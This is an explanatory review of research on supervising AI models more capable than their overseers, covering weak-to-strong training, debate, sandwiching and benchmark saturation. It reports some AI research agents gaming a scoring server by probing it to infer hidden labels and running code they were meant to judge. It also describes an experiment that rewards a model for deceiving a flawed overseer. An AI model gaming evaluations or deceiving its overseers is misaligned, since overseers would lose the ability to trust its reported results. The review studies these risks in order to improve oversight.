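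OpenAI's student models did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must agree on a wrong answer at least 10% of the time. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because a larger model has more capacity to imitate.

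### Results on three kinds of task

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of training compute. Burns and colleagues describe each model's size by comparison with a better-known model, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is roughly as capable as GPT-2, but GPT-2 itself was not in the series.

The language tasks came from 22 existing datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted into questions with two possible answers. In the chess puzzles, models had to give the best first move. The last task, reward modelling, was to predict which of several replies people preferred, using data from ChatGPT's training.

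| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even at very large gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% at small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Stays low |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing. Better supervisors also led to a higher performance gap recovered (PGR) on both the language and chess tasks, so student size only partly explained the PGR.

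The language tasks may have suited large models especially well. In a test on seven of the datasets, the largest models did about as well after seeing five solved examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. The models' knowledge was easy to bring out, so even a poor supervisor could bring it out. Burns and colleagues left open why reward modelling was so much harder.

The reward modelling result matters most for current practice, because RLHF relies on reward models. If people become the weak supervisors, a reward model that recovers a tenth of the performance gap will mostly reproduce what they can already judge. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

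### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

One way to reduce copying is to add a term to the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label.

In the simplest version, which EleutherAI sets out, this is the same as training the student towards a blend of two answers:

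target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The weight α is a number between 0 and 1. The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to 1 for true or 0 for false. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 70% chance of being true, the student gives it 20%, and α is 0.5. The student's answer rounds to 0, so the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.35. Plain training would have pulled the student towards "true", but the new target is still closer to "false". If the student had started at 80%, its answer would have rounded to 1, making the target 0.85.

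On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor performed nearly as well as a GPT-3.5-level model. On many datasets, the students recovered almost the whole gap.

For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, so an experiment without the largest models would have given no reason to use it. This makes sense because the method also reinforces the student's confident mistakes. It should help only if the student's own predictions are usually better than the supervisor's labels, which is more likely when the student is far more capable than the supervisor. The method also did badly on datasets where larger models performed worse even with correct labels.

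The researchers checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which risks producing methods that work only on the cases they checked. But they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets aside until the end, so they hadn't tuned the method on the model that showed the large gain.

### Crossing the gap in smaller steps

On chess, PGR fell from high to low as the gap between the models grew, which suggests crossing a large gap in several small steps. In this method, called bootstrapping, a weak model labels data for a slightly stronger one, which labels data for a stronger one still, and so on. It imitates an old proposal for aligning advanced AI, in which people align a system only slightly more capable than themselves and use it to help align the next.

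Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping, which put two intermediate models between the weak supervisor and the final student. Chess accuracy levelled off with plain training as the gap widened but kept rising with bootstrapping, and the largest students benefited most. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks in early tests, and not at all in reward modelling. This is unsurprising, because wider gaps hadn't lowered PGR on those tasks.

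Reward modelling improved with a different method. Before training the student on the weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This extra training raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received it too. They acknowledge that some replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself could have given the student help that a real weak supervisor couldn't provide.

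No single method worked on all three tasks. The confidence loss helped with language and bootstrapping helped with chess, so someone supervising a superhuman model would need to know in advance what kind of task it was to choose a method.

### Learning the mistakes by training too long

Students usually kept improving throughout training when the gap was small. When it was large, their accuracy often rose at first and then fell before they had finished one pass through the data. They were overfitting to the supervisor's errors without seeing any example twice, whereas overfitting ordinarily happens when a model memorises examples it sees repeatedly.

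This can be true even though larger students were found to copy fewer errors. A likely explanation is that a student far ahead of its supervisor has more accuracy to lose. It learns what the task is from the early labels, and after that, many of its remaining disagreements with the supervisor are cases where the student was right.

Researchers could avoid much of the damage by stopping training at the best moment. On the language tasks, using ground-truth labels to choose that moment raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. In reward modelling, it added about 5. But nobody would have ground-truth labels when supervising a superhuman model, and stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower on the language tasks than stopping with ground-truth labels. At large gaps, the confidence loss reduced the advantage of stopping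 with ground-truth labels instead of weak ones from 15 points to about 5.

Another remedy is to improve the labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that removing labels that seem wrong can leave a poorer set of questions, so the student does badly on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions. On two mathematics benchmarks with three families of models, the method raised PGR substantially, to 100% for some models.

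### How disagreement is related to the gain

There is a mathematical reason to expect a student to gain from disagreeing with its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a simplified version of the problem in which models predict numbers and researchers measure error as the average squared difference. They proved that, under certain conditions:

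student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the student reproduces the labels exactly, the misfit is 0 and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

The proof can be pictured on a map, where the rules the student could learn form a region that contains the true rule but not the supervisor's. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor's rule. If the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, that point must be closer to the true rule than the supervisor's rule is. The student improves on the supervisor because it can't represent some of the supervisor's mistakes.

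Greater capability can help or hurt a student model. A model that understands the data better is more likely to be able to learn the true rule, but one flexible enough to learn any rule could also learn all of its supervisor's mistakes. In OpenAI's experiments, larger students disagreed with their supervisors' errors more often, which suggests that the first effect was stronger.

Misfit can be measured without correct labels, so the result could help someone supervise a superhuman model. But disagreement with the weak supervisor doesn't by itself prove that the student is right. The convexity condition holds when training adjusts only a model's final layer, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network. The guarantee also weakens if the student can't represent the true rule or if there are too few examples. Charikar and colleagues also found that when pretraining data was scarce, a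 simpler model could develop a better representation of the data than a more complex one, and so be the better student.

### Why the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues identify two ways in which their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model.

Imitation saliency is one difference between these experiments and human supervision of future models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because they will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. A model trained on human labels could therefore learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in imitating small language models, so they were less likely to learn to copy their supervisors. The finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes could reverse when the supervisors are people.

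The other difficulty is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data came from people who could do most of these tasks, and probably included questions very similar to those in the tests. The weak labels only had to elicit what the students had already learned from human writing. People have not written down superhuman knowledge, so a model may represent it in a form that is harder to elicit.

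The researchers tested this second concern with images. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. The DINO models still did much better than AlexNet, so weak supervision can sometimes bring out abilities that pretraining never demonstrated. But people recognise objects easily, so the result doesn't show what would happen with knowledge that no person has. The researchers also suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest available models, to check whether human mistakes lead to similar results.

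The design works with any pair of weak and strong models, so researchers can run it on small ones with little compute. Findings from small models may not hold for large ones, and those about the confidence loss didn't.

### What small open models could reproduce

When Burns and colleagues published their results, OpenAI released code and launched a $10 million grants programme to encourage others to work on the problem. Most later experiments have used models much smaller than GPT-4.

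EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters, as the student. Students outperformed their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. On four others, all the models were almost perfect. So a student doesn't have to be as large as GPT-4 to outperform its supervisor.

The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall on OpenAI's charts and found that the confidence loss had little effect at that point in OpenAI's results too. EleutherAI's result is therefore consistent with OpenAI's, and provides little evidence about larger models.

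EleutherAI tried several other ideas, including having the student relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels, and using simple classifiers on the student's internal activations to find and remove suspicious labels. None of these ideas consistently helped. The team suggested that plain training might already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks, but warned that its negative results might not hold for larger models.

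*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports a worse result for the confidence loss on a different kind of task. The student had to write helpful replies rather than choose between two labels, and it trained on replies from a weaker model. Two popular benchmarks measured how often a judge preferred the student's replies to a reference model's.

| Training method | Qwen2.5 3B to 7B | Llama 3B to 8B |
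|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Plain training on the weak model's replies | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| With the confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Plain training, after first improving the weak model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive method | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Training with the confidence loss left both students worse than they were before the experiment. Most of the damage seems to come from learning to write like a weaker model, since training without this loss did even more harm. Both students had already been trained as assistants, so the new training could undo good behavior they had learned.

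The contrastive method first trains the weak model to produce replies that people would prefer. It then generates examples for the student, favouring words that this training made more likely. The examples therefore reflect mainly what the weak model learned about good replies, and fewer of its general weaknesses. A final stage trains the student to prefer these replies to its own.

With this method, a 7B student gained more from a 7B supervisor than from a 1.5B one. Larger students also gained more, with a bigger improvement from 3B to 7B than from 1.5B to 3B. Both patterns match the 2023 language results, where PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and of the student. But there is no capability gap when one 7B model supervises another, so the biggest improvement came in the case least like supervising a superhuman model. No student had more than 8 billion parameters, so these experiments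 don't show whether the method would help a much larger one.

### Supervisors facing unfamiliar data

In the 2023 experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. But people supervising advanced AI may have to judge material that is new to them as well as difficult. For example, a radiologist used to one type of scanner may misread images from another.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) tested this by training weak supervisors on ordinary photographs and then having them label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student was less accurate than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. This happened even though the student was a DINO model, the kind that had easily outperformed AlexNet on undistorted images.

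The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while the student trains. Training starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, so that the student learns something about the task before it has to weight them. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no access to correct answers. RAVEN outperformed the best alternative by 55% on images, 57% on text classification and 33% on preferences.

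The text experiments used supervisors with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters and students with 7 to 14 billion, plus a 70-billion-parameter student for medical questions, which makes this one of the larger follow-up studies. But the method works by finding the supervisors that perform best on unfamiliar data, so it couldn't correct a mistake that every human expert made.

### Asking less of the weak supervisor

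A supervisor that can't label an answer correctly may still give useful feedback on it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model critiques a strong model's answer, and the strong model uses the critique to revise it. For example, the weak model could suggest checking a missing condition even if it can't produce the solution itself.

| Task | Weak critic | Strong model | Strong model alone | After critique |
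|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | Phi-4, 14B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following instructions | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | Phi-4, 14B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The weak critic solved only 40% of the mathematics problems itself. But there were just 60 problems, so the strong model's gain amounts to two more correct answers. The improvement was large on instruction-following, where a critic can often spot a missed requirement without special knowledge. The strong model also got a second attempt only when it had a critique, so some of the benefit may have come from revising the answer, whatever the critique said.

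When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, most of the benefit on the science questions disappeared. They therefore keep a critique for training only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. They then train the strong model to produce the improved answers without a critique. This filter needs an answer key, so the method can't yet train a model on problems whose answers nobody can check. The experiments also don't show whether a critic this small could help a model much larger than 14B.

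Debate can also improve weak labels before a student trains on them. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two other models debate whether an answer to a science question is right, and the weak supervisor reads their final arguments before labelling it. The student then trains on these labels, so the experiment combines debate with weak-to-strong training.

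*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) uses the strong model to produce the debate. The weak model learns the task with these arguments as context, then labels the data for the strong student. The arguments can be long and hard for one weak model to use, so the method combines the judgments of several. Lang and colleagues report that debate helped the weak model extract reliable information from an untrustworthy strong model, and that the combined method improved results on the language datasets OpenAI had used.

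As in other debate experiments, the benefit depends on a weak model that can tell which debater is right. Plain weak-to-strong training already worked best on the language datasets, so an improvement in reward modelling, where students had recovered only about a tenth of the gap, would be stronger evidence that debate can fix the cases that plain training can't.

### AI agents search for better methods

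In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to search for better training methods. Opus 4.6 is far more capable than both the weak supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results, and a separate server returned the PGR of each attempt.

The main task was to predict which chatbot replies people preferred, similar to the reward modelling task that had produced poor results in 2023. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

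That figure probably overstates real progress. The agents could submit unlimited attempts, so they could select methods that happened to suit the test questions. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Others worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, and in mathematics one told the student to pick the most common answer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarises the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

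A better check applied the agents' two best methods to tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The first method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at programming, because it relied on what that model could already do without training, which was much less for code. At least one method therefore worked beyond its original task, though only on models of the same size.

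The results did not carry over to a large model. The researchers tried one of the agents' methods, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method first prompts the untrained strong model to pick the better of two replies, and uses its answers to estimate which weak labels are wrong. It then trains the strong model on the corrected labels and uses the model's improved judgments to correct the labels again. On Sonnet 4, the method raised the score by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

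The method failed at its first step because the large model's preferences between the replies were too weak to show which labels needed correcting. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they asked the model too simply, and that letting it reason before choosing might have worked. They tested only one idea at this scale, so the failure is weak evidence against the agents' methods in general.

Experiments on small models may also miss methods that would work on larger ones. Several of the agents' ideas used reinforcement learning or learning from examples in a prompt, and most of these failed. The researchers think the 4B student may have lacked the ability to benefit from them. They also think agents working directly with large models might find better methods than any that experiments on small models can identify.

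## Can researchers create a gap without a more capable model?

Researchers who can't get a more capable model can put the overseer at a disadvantage instead. They can hide text it needs, limit its time, replace it with a smaller model, or program it to make particular mistakes. They can also use a narrow system that already beats people at one task, such as a chess engine. Each of these methods reproduces only part of the problem of supervising a more capable system.

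### Hiding the text

Hiding the text is popular partly for practical reasons, which Khan and colleagues give in their advice to other researchers. It forces the judge to rely on the debaters and lets researchers use the best available model as the judge. Long stories also help because they contain quotations that seem to support either answer, so models told to defend a wrong answer concede less often than they do on exam questions.

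Researchers can easily measure the gap by testing the judge with and without the story. Debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy that model judges lost by not seeing the story.

Hiding a text from the judge creates a smaller gap when the judge already knows the subject. Kenton and colleagues point out that language models probably know many of the facts in BoolQ's questions about Wikipedia articles. Using little-known science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s mostly avoids this problem.

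Hiding a text from the judge preserves one important feature of the real problem: the overseer sees only what an untrusted party chooses to show it. A company's managers would be in this position if an AI system had read all the company's files and they had read almost none. But the judge in these experiments could do the task itself if it were given the story, and there is no equivalent way to give an overseer the ability to follow a superhuman argument.

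### Limiting the overseer's time

Researchers could create a range of overseers by varying how long people have to read the stories in the QuALITY benchmark. On the questions that Khan and colleagues selected, most readers with less time answered incorrectly and all readers with more time answered correctly, and time was the only difference between the two groups.

A hurried overseer can still check a model's claims against the source. If the model quotes a scene at a spaceport as settling the question, the overseer can read the lines around the quotation to see whether it is misleading. Much real oversight has the same time limit. For example, a reviewer may have access to a whole program but no time to read it all. Hurried overseers also make real human mistakes, such as skimming or trusting a first impression.

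The weakness of a time limit is that an employer could close the gap by paying for more hours. The limit also makes some comparisons unfair, since reading a long debate uses up minutes the overseer could have spent on the story. A method may then look worse because it is slow, even if its arguments are good.

A similar restriction can apply to models. A model that can take in only a few pages at once could question another that has read the entire book, then check the answers by looking up particular passages.

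### A missing document or a missing ability?

The main objection to both methods is that lacking a document is different from being unable to follow the reasoning in it. A judge who hasn't seen a lease can decide whether the tenant may keep a dog once a lawyer reads out the clause about pets. But if a case depends on how twelve tax rules interact, the judge may have all twelve and still be unable to tell which lawyer is right.

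Kenton and colleagues' results seem to support this objection. Debate helped most judges when it gave them access to a hidden article, but made little difference when they had the same material as the debaters. If hiding a text were a good stand-in for a skill gap, the two kinds of task should have given more similar results.

The two forms are hard to compare directly, though, because the judges don't have the same room to improve. A judge who scores 50% without an article can gain 50 points, while one who already scores 85% on an exam can gain only 15. The debaters' knowledge also differs, even when the questions are the same. One set of graduate-level science questions appeared in both forms, but in the hidden-text version the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so they knew much more than in the other version, and more than the judge.

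The successful debates in the study by Elasky and colleagues, where nothing was hidden, support a reply to the objection. An input that makes a program fail serves the same purpose as a quotation, because in both cases the stronger party searches a large amount of material for the small piece that matters and gives it to the weaker party to verify.

Khan and colleagues expect useful debates on any subject to depend on evidence like verified quotations. Debaters might need to run simulations when arguing about mathematics, and could cite experimental data when arguing about physics. Without verified quotations, they note, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. In a survey, 13 of the 16 human judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations.

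But the reply covers only the part of oversight that consists of finding evidence. Even in the story debates, finding evidence sometimes wasn't enough. Of the debates that people misjudged, 26% involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14% required a large inference beyond the text. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that a stronger model may have knowledge it can't easily cite. Kenton and colleagues doubt that overseers of superhuman systems will have a tool as convenient as one that confirms quotations.

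On some logic puzzles, the judge heard the right objection and still reached the wrong verdict, and no quotation would have corrected this. Hidden-text experiments are therefore a reasonable way to test whether a method can bring out evidence, but they are poor tests of whether it can help with reasoning that is too difficult for the overseer.

### A smaller or older model as the overseer

A weaker model gives researchers a real skill gap. In artificial sandwiching, such a model replaces the non-expert person in a sandwiching experiment. The great advantage is speed, since an experiment with people usually takes weeks to set up, while one with models can run in a few hours. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from models.

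Researchers can learn about oversight from a capability gap only if the overseer has a reason to distrust the stronger model. If that model is more capable and trying to help, the overseer should just accept its answers.

Kenton and colleagues ran a version of consultancy in which the model acting as consultant chose which answer to argue for. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 84%. Judges were about equally convinced whether the model was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, judges did slightly worse on the questions the model had got right but much better on those it had got wrong.

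So the experimenter has to build in some conflict. Debate does this by giving the two models opposing goals. The experimenter can also make the stronger model unreliable, for instance by having a chess adviser suggest a random move one time in ten. But random blunders are usually easy to spot, whereas a deceptive adviser would look for a blunder that seemed like a good move.

Most of these experiments also leave out a central part of sandwiching. A person using an AI system normally wants something specific and has to get the system to understand it. An overseer that only chooses between two fixed answers has no goal to communicate. A closer imitation would give the small model a goal in its private instructions, then test whether the larger model pursues it.

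It's also doubtful that small models make the same mistakes as people. Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to. The models were overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places and was still more than 98% confident. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest, and speculated that models favour others from their own family.

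Making a model judge reason more like a person isn't straightforward either. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on debates between people. Training it to give only the correct answer made it about as accurate as Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate human judges' reasoning made it worse. Carro and colleagues gave model judges false beliefs like those of the human participants, but in most settings debate still didn't produce comparable gains.

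Chess shows the same problem more simply. A programmer can make an engine lose more often by limiting how many moves ahead it searches, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that this doesn't make it play like a weaker person. The strongest version of Stockfish, one of the best engines, predicts the moves of even fairly weak players better than its weakened versions do. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched human moves more often than the weakened versions of Stockfish did, but its accuracy was about the same for players at every level.

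When a small model is the overseer, a method may fail because the model makes a mistake that people wouldn't, or succeed by correcting a fault that people don't have. Artificial sandwiching is a good way to discard clumsy versions of a method before paying for human participants, but it can't replace them.

### Overseers with planted flaws

A researcher can choose which mistakes an overseer will make. Researchers have done this in a simplified version of the party game Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue to point a partner towards the good words on the table and away from the bad ones. A language model with 7 billion parameters gives the clue. The partner is a program that guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it has guessed.

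The overseer is another short program, which predicts the score and rewards the model accordingly. With six good words and four bad ones, a flawless overseer can work out the score exactly. The researchers then introduced three flaws and two ways of helping:

- A lazy overseer doesn't go through all the good words. The model can help by listing the words its clue is aiming at.
- A negligent overseer overlooks some of the bad words. A second model can help by naming a bad word that the partner would guess too early.
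- A biased overseer misjudges how similar two words are. Neither kind of help corrects this.

These matches between flaw and remedy are not really findings, because they follow from how the researchers wrote the programs. The more interesting question is what the model learns when a flaw remains. To find out, the researchers deliberately rewarded it for fooling the overseer:

reward = O + α(O − R)

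Here O is the score given by the flawed overseer, R is the score the overseer would give without the flaw, and α sets how much the model gains from deception. If an honest clue would score 3 points with or without the flaw, its reward is 3 for any α. A misleading clue might score 3 with the flaw but only 1 without it. If α is 0.5, its reward is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, so the model learns to prefer the misleading clue.

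With a mildly negligent overseer and α at 0.375, the true score fell by about 0.65 words per clue, but the overseer's score fell by only about 0.05, so an overseer watching only that score would hardly have noticed. When the model had to list its target words, a drop of about 0.3 required a worse flaw and twice the incentive.

With this approach, unlike in any human experiment, researchers know the right answer and the exact cause of every mistake, so they can measure how much pressure a method withstands before a model starts to exploit it. But they also chose the flaw, whereas people who supervise a real system don't know all their own weaknesses. Those people can't learn about a bias they have never noticed from a remedy for laziness.

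### How weak can the overseer be?

All the methods so far widen the gap by lowering the overseer's performance, which works only while the overseer can still use the help it gets. For a given method and task, the largest useful gap is therefore:

largest useful gap = model's ability − lowest ability at which the overseer can use the help

Suppose the model scores 75 on some task and overseers need to score at least 50 to follow its explanations. The useful gap is then at most 25 points, and only a more capable model can widen it. A researcher could pick an overseer who scores 30 and report a gap of 45, but if the method then failed, the overseer's inability to follow the explanations would be enough to account for the failure.

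Kenton and colleagues ran into this limit with Gemma 7B. Khan and colleagues saw signs of it when they showed judges a few solved examples before each debate. The examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as it saw more of them.

Weak judges also make debaters' skill harder to measure. Debaters' ratings were spread over a wider range when GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates than when weaker models did, because GPT-4-Turbo could more easily tell good arguments from bad ones. A researcher with a weak judge might wrongly conclude that the debaters' skill hardly matters.

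No single minimum for overseer capability applies to every experiment. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who knew little about a topic still gained from debate, so an overseer doesn't need to know much about the subject. The ability to weigh arguments seems to matter more. The minimum also depends on the overseer's task. In the Codenames experiments, an overseer made about nine word comparisons per clue when working alone and just over two when it had critiques to check. A method that breaks the job into easier pieces lets researchers use a weaker overseer, and so create a wider gap with the same model.

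Elasky and colleagues suggest that researchers check in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, the two conditions their successful pairings met. The judge's raw capability did not predict which pairings would benefit. The test is still a hypothesis, but it takes little work compared with running a full experiment with an unsuitable overseer.

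### Systems that already beat people

Instead of weakening the overseer, researchers can choose a task at which machines are already superhuman. Chess is an obvious candidate, since a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and engines have become much stronger since.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a player gets advice from a much stronger chess program. The advice is either friendly, meant to help the player win, or deceptive, meant to make the player lose. The player knows how likely each kind is but not which one they are getting. On each turn, the player chooses a move before seeing the advice and may then switch to a suggested one, so researchers can tell whether the advice had any effect.

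The researchers would then measure how low the chance of a friendly adviser can fall before players do best by ignoring the advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news about supervising powerful AI than a threshold of 20%. The researchers could also test whether it helps to let players question the adviser, or to have a friendly and a deceptive adviser debate in front of them.

Some versions of the experiment would be uninformative because the player should follow the advice without understanding it. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and the player's adviser knows which one but has only a 20% chance of being friendly. Following the advice wins 20% of the time, while guessing wins 10%. A chess player in a hopeless position faces much the same choice. Miller and colleagues suggest tracking the player's estimated chance of winning to recognise these cases.

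Even a friendly chess adviser would have problems, because the best move can look bizarre to a person and a deceptive adviser can say anything an honest one can. This is particularly clear in endgames with six pieces or fewer, for which databases record perfect play. The player can see the whole board, but the correct moves may still make no sense to anyone. Of the substitutes for a more capable model, this comes closest to the case of the judge who has all the tax rules but can't follow the argument.

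The proposal doesn't seem to have led to a published experiment with superhuman engines. The nearest thing is *Deception Chess*, an informal trial in which all three advisers were people, one honest and two deceptive. A computer program was only the opponent. By very rough estimates, the player had a rating of about 850, the program 1,250 and the advisers 1,550. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent would win only about one game in eleven.

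The player won, but he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. He had mostly judged the moves instead of the people suggesting them, and found it much easier to recognise a good move than to come up with one. A deceiver invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, hoping to steer him away from what looked like the best move. Later analysis showed that the danger was real, so the lie had probably saved him from a serious mistake.

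This is encouraging but very weak evidence. The deceivers gave mostly good advice at first to win the player's trust, and the program then collapsed before they could do much damage. The organiser ran only two games, and a superhuman adviser would presumably not save the player by accident.

Chess has two drawbacks that a better experiment wouldn't remove. An engine produces moves and numbers, not explanations, so a language model would have to turn its analysis into arguments, whose quality would depend on that model. Chess disputes are also unusually easy to settle, because with enough time the two sides can play out the moves and see who wins. Cotra's original proposal ruled out Go for a similar reason.

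The chess engine does so well in the table below because the table's four properties don't include these drawbacks. The last column covers only whether researchers can do without one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

| Substitute | Skill gap | Realistic overseer errors | Ground truth | No frontier model needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | No, only an information gap | Yes, if people judge | Yes | Yes, if the debaters can argue well enough |
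| Time limit | Mostly no, since more time closes the gap | Yes, those of hurried people | Yes | Yes, if the model can give useful help |
| Smaller or older model as overseer | Yes, down to the lowest useful ability | Doubtful | Yes, on tasks with an answer key | Yes for small gaps, no for large ones |
| Overseer with planted flaws | No, only the chosen defect | No | Yes, and the cause of each error is known | Yes |
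| Chess engine as adviser | Yes, and a very large one | Yes, if people play | Yes, and exact in small endgames | Yes, unless the advice needs explaining in words |

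## Who checks the answers once models outperform the experts?

A chess engine can stand in for a superhuman adviser only because databases and long analysis can establish which move was right. For most tasks, experts have to judge which answers are right. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation in a sandwiching experiment as an upper bound on how well anyone can supervise the model. Once the model outperforms the experts, they can't reliably tell good oversight from bad.

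Each improvement in models therefore changes which tasks researchers can use. The invented figures below show how accurate each party is on two sets of questions.

| Task | Non-expert | Expert | Model in 2024 | Model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions | 55% | 90% | 75% | 96% |
| Faults in bridge designs | 30% | 85% | 25% | 65% |

In 2024, only the tax questions suit a sandwiching experiment, because the model knows less about bridges than a lay person does. By 2026, the bridge designs are usable, but the tax experts can no longer mark the model's work. If the experts get 10 of 100 tax questions wrong and the model gets 4 different ones wrong, they disagree on 14, and the experts are right on only 4 of those. The experts would therefore give a lower mark to an overseer who sensibly sided with the model than to one who repeated their mistakes.

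In 2026, the researcher still has one good task, the bridge designs. When the model overtakes the engineers, the researcher will need a third task, and eventually there will be no harder task that experts can do reliably.

In 2024, GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, seemed too hard for Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters. By May 2026 it was "clearly saturated", according to *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. A benchmark is saturated when the best models do too well for it to measure further progress.

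Epoch's article says that benchmark designers used to want tasks that were text-only, were easy to grade, took experts a few hours, and could be done better by experts than by models. Designers now have to give up at least one of these properties. Adding pictures keeps experts ahead for now. When Epoch's staff photographed the parts of an IKEA kit and asked which step of the manual first used each one, top models scored around 40%. Longer tasks may also keep experts ahead, but they cost more to write and grade. The other two options, using tasks that are hard to grade or problems that no expert can solve, make it harder to find a trusted answer.

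*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that new benchmarks are already becoming more expensive to create and grade. In mathematics, the difficulty is writing hard questions that have clean, simple answers. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* adds that a new benchmark is increasingly unlikely to last more than a year.

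### Errors in the answer key

Experts can also get the answers wrong before any model overtakes them, even on a benchmark that looks like an ideal source of ground truth. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, but a program can check the final answer.

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review, the revision of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In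 Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7.

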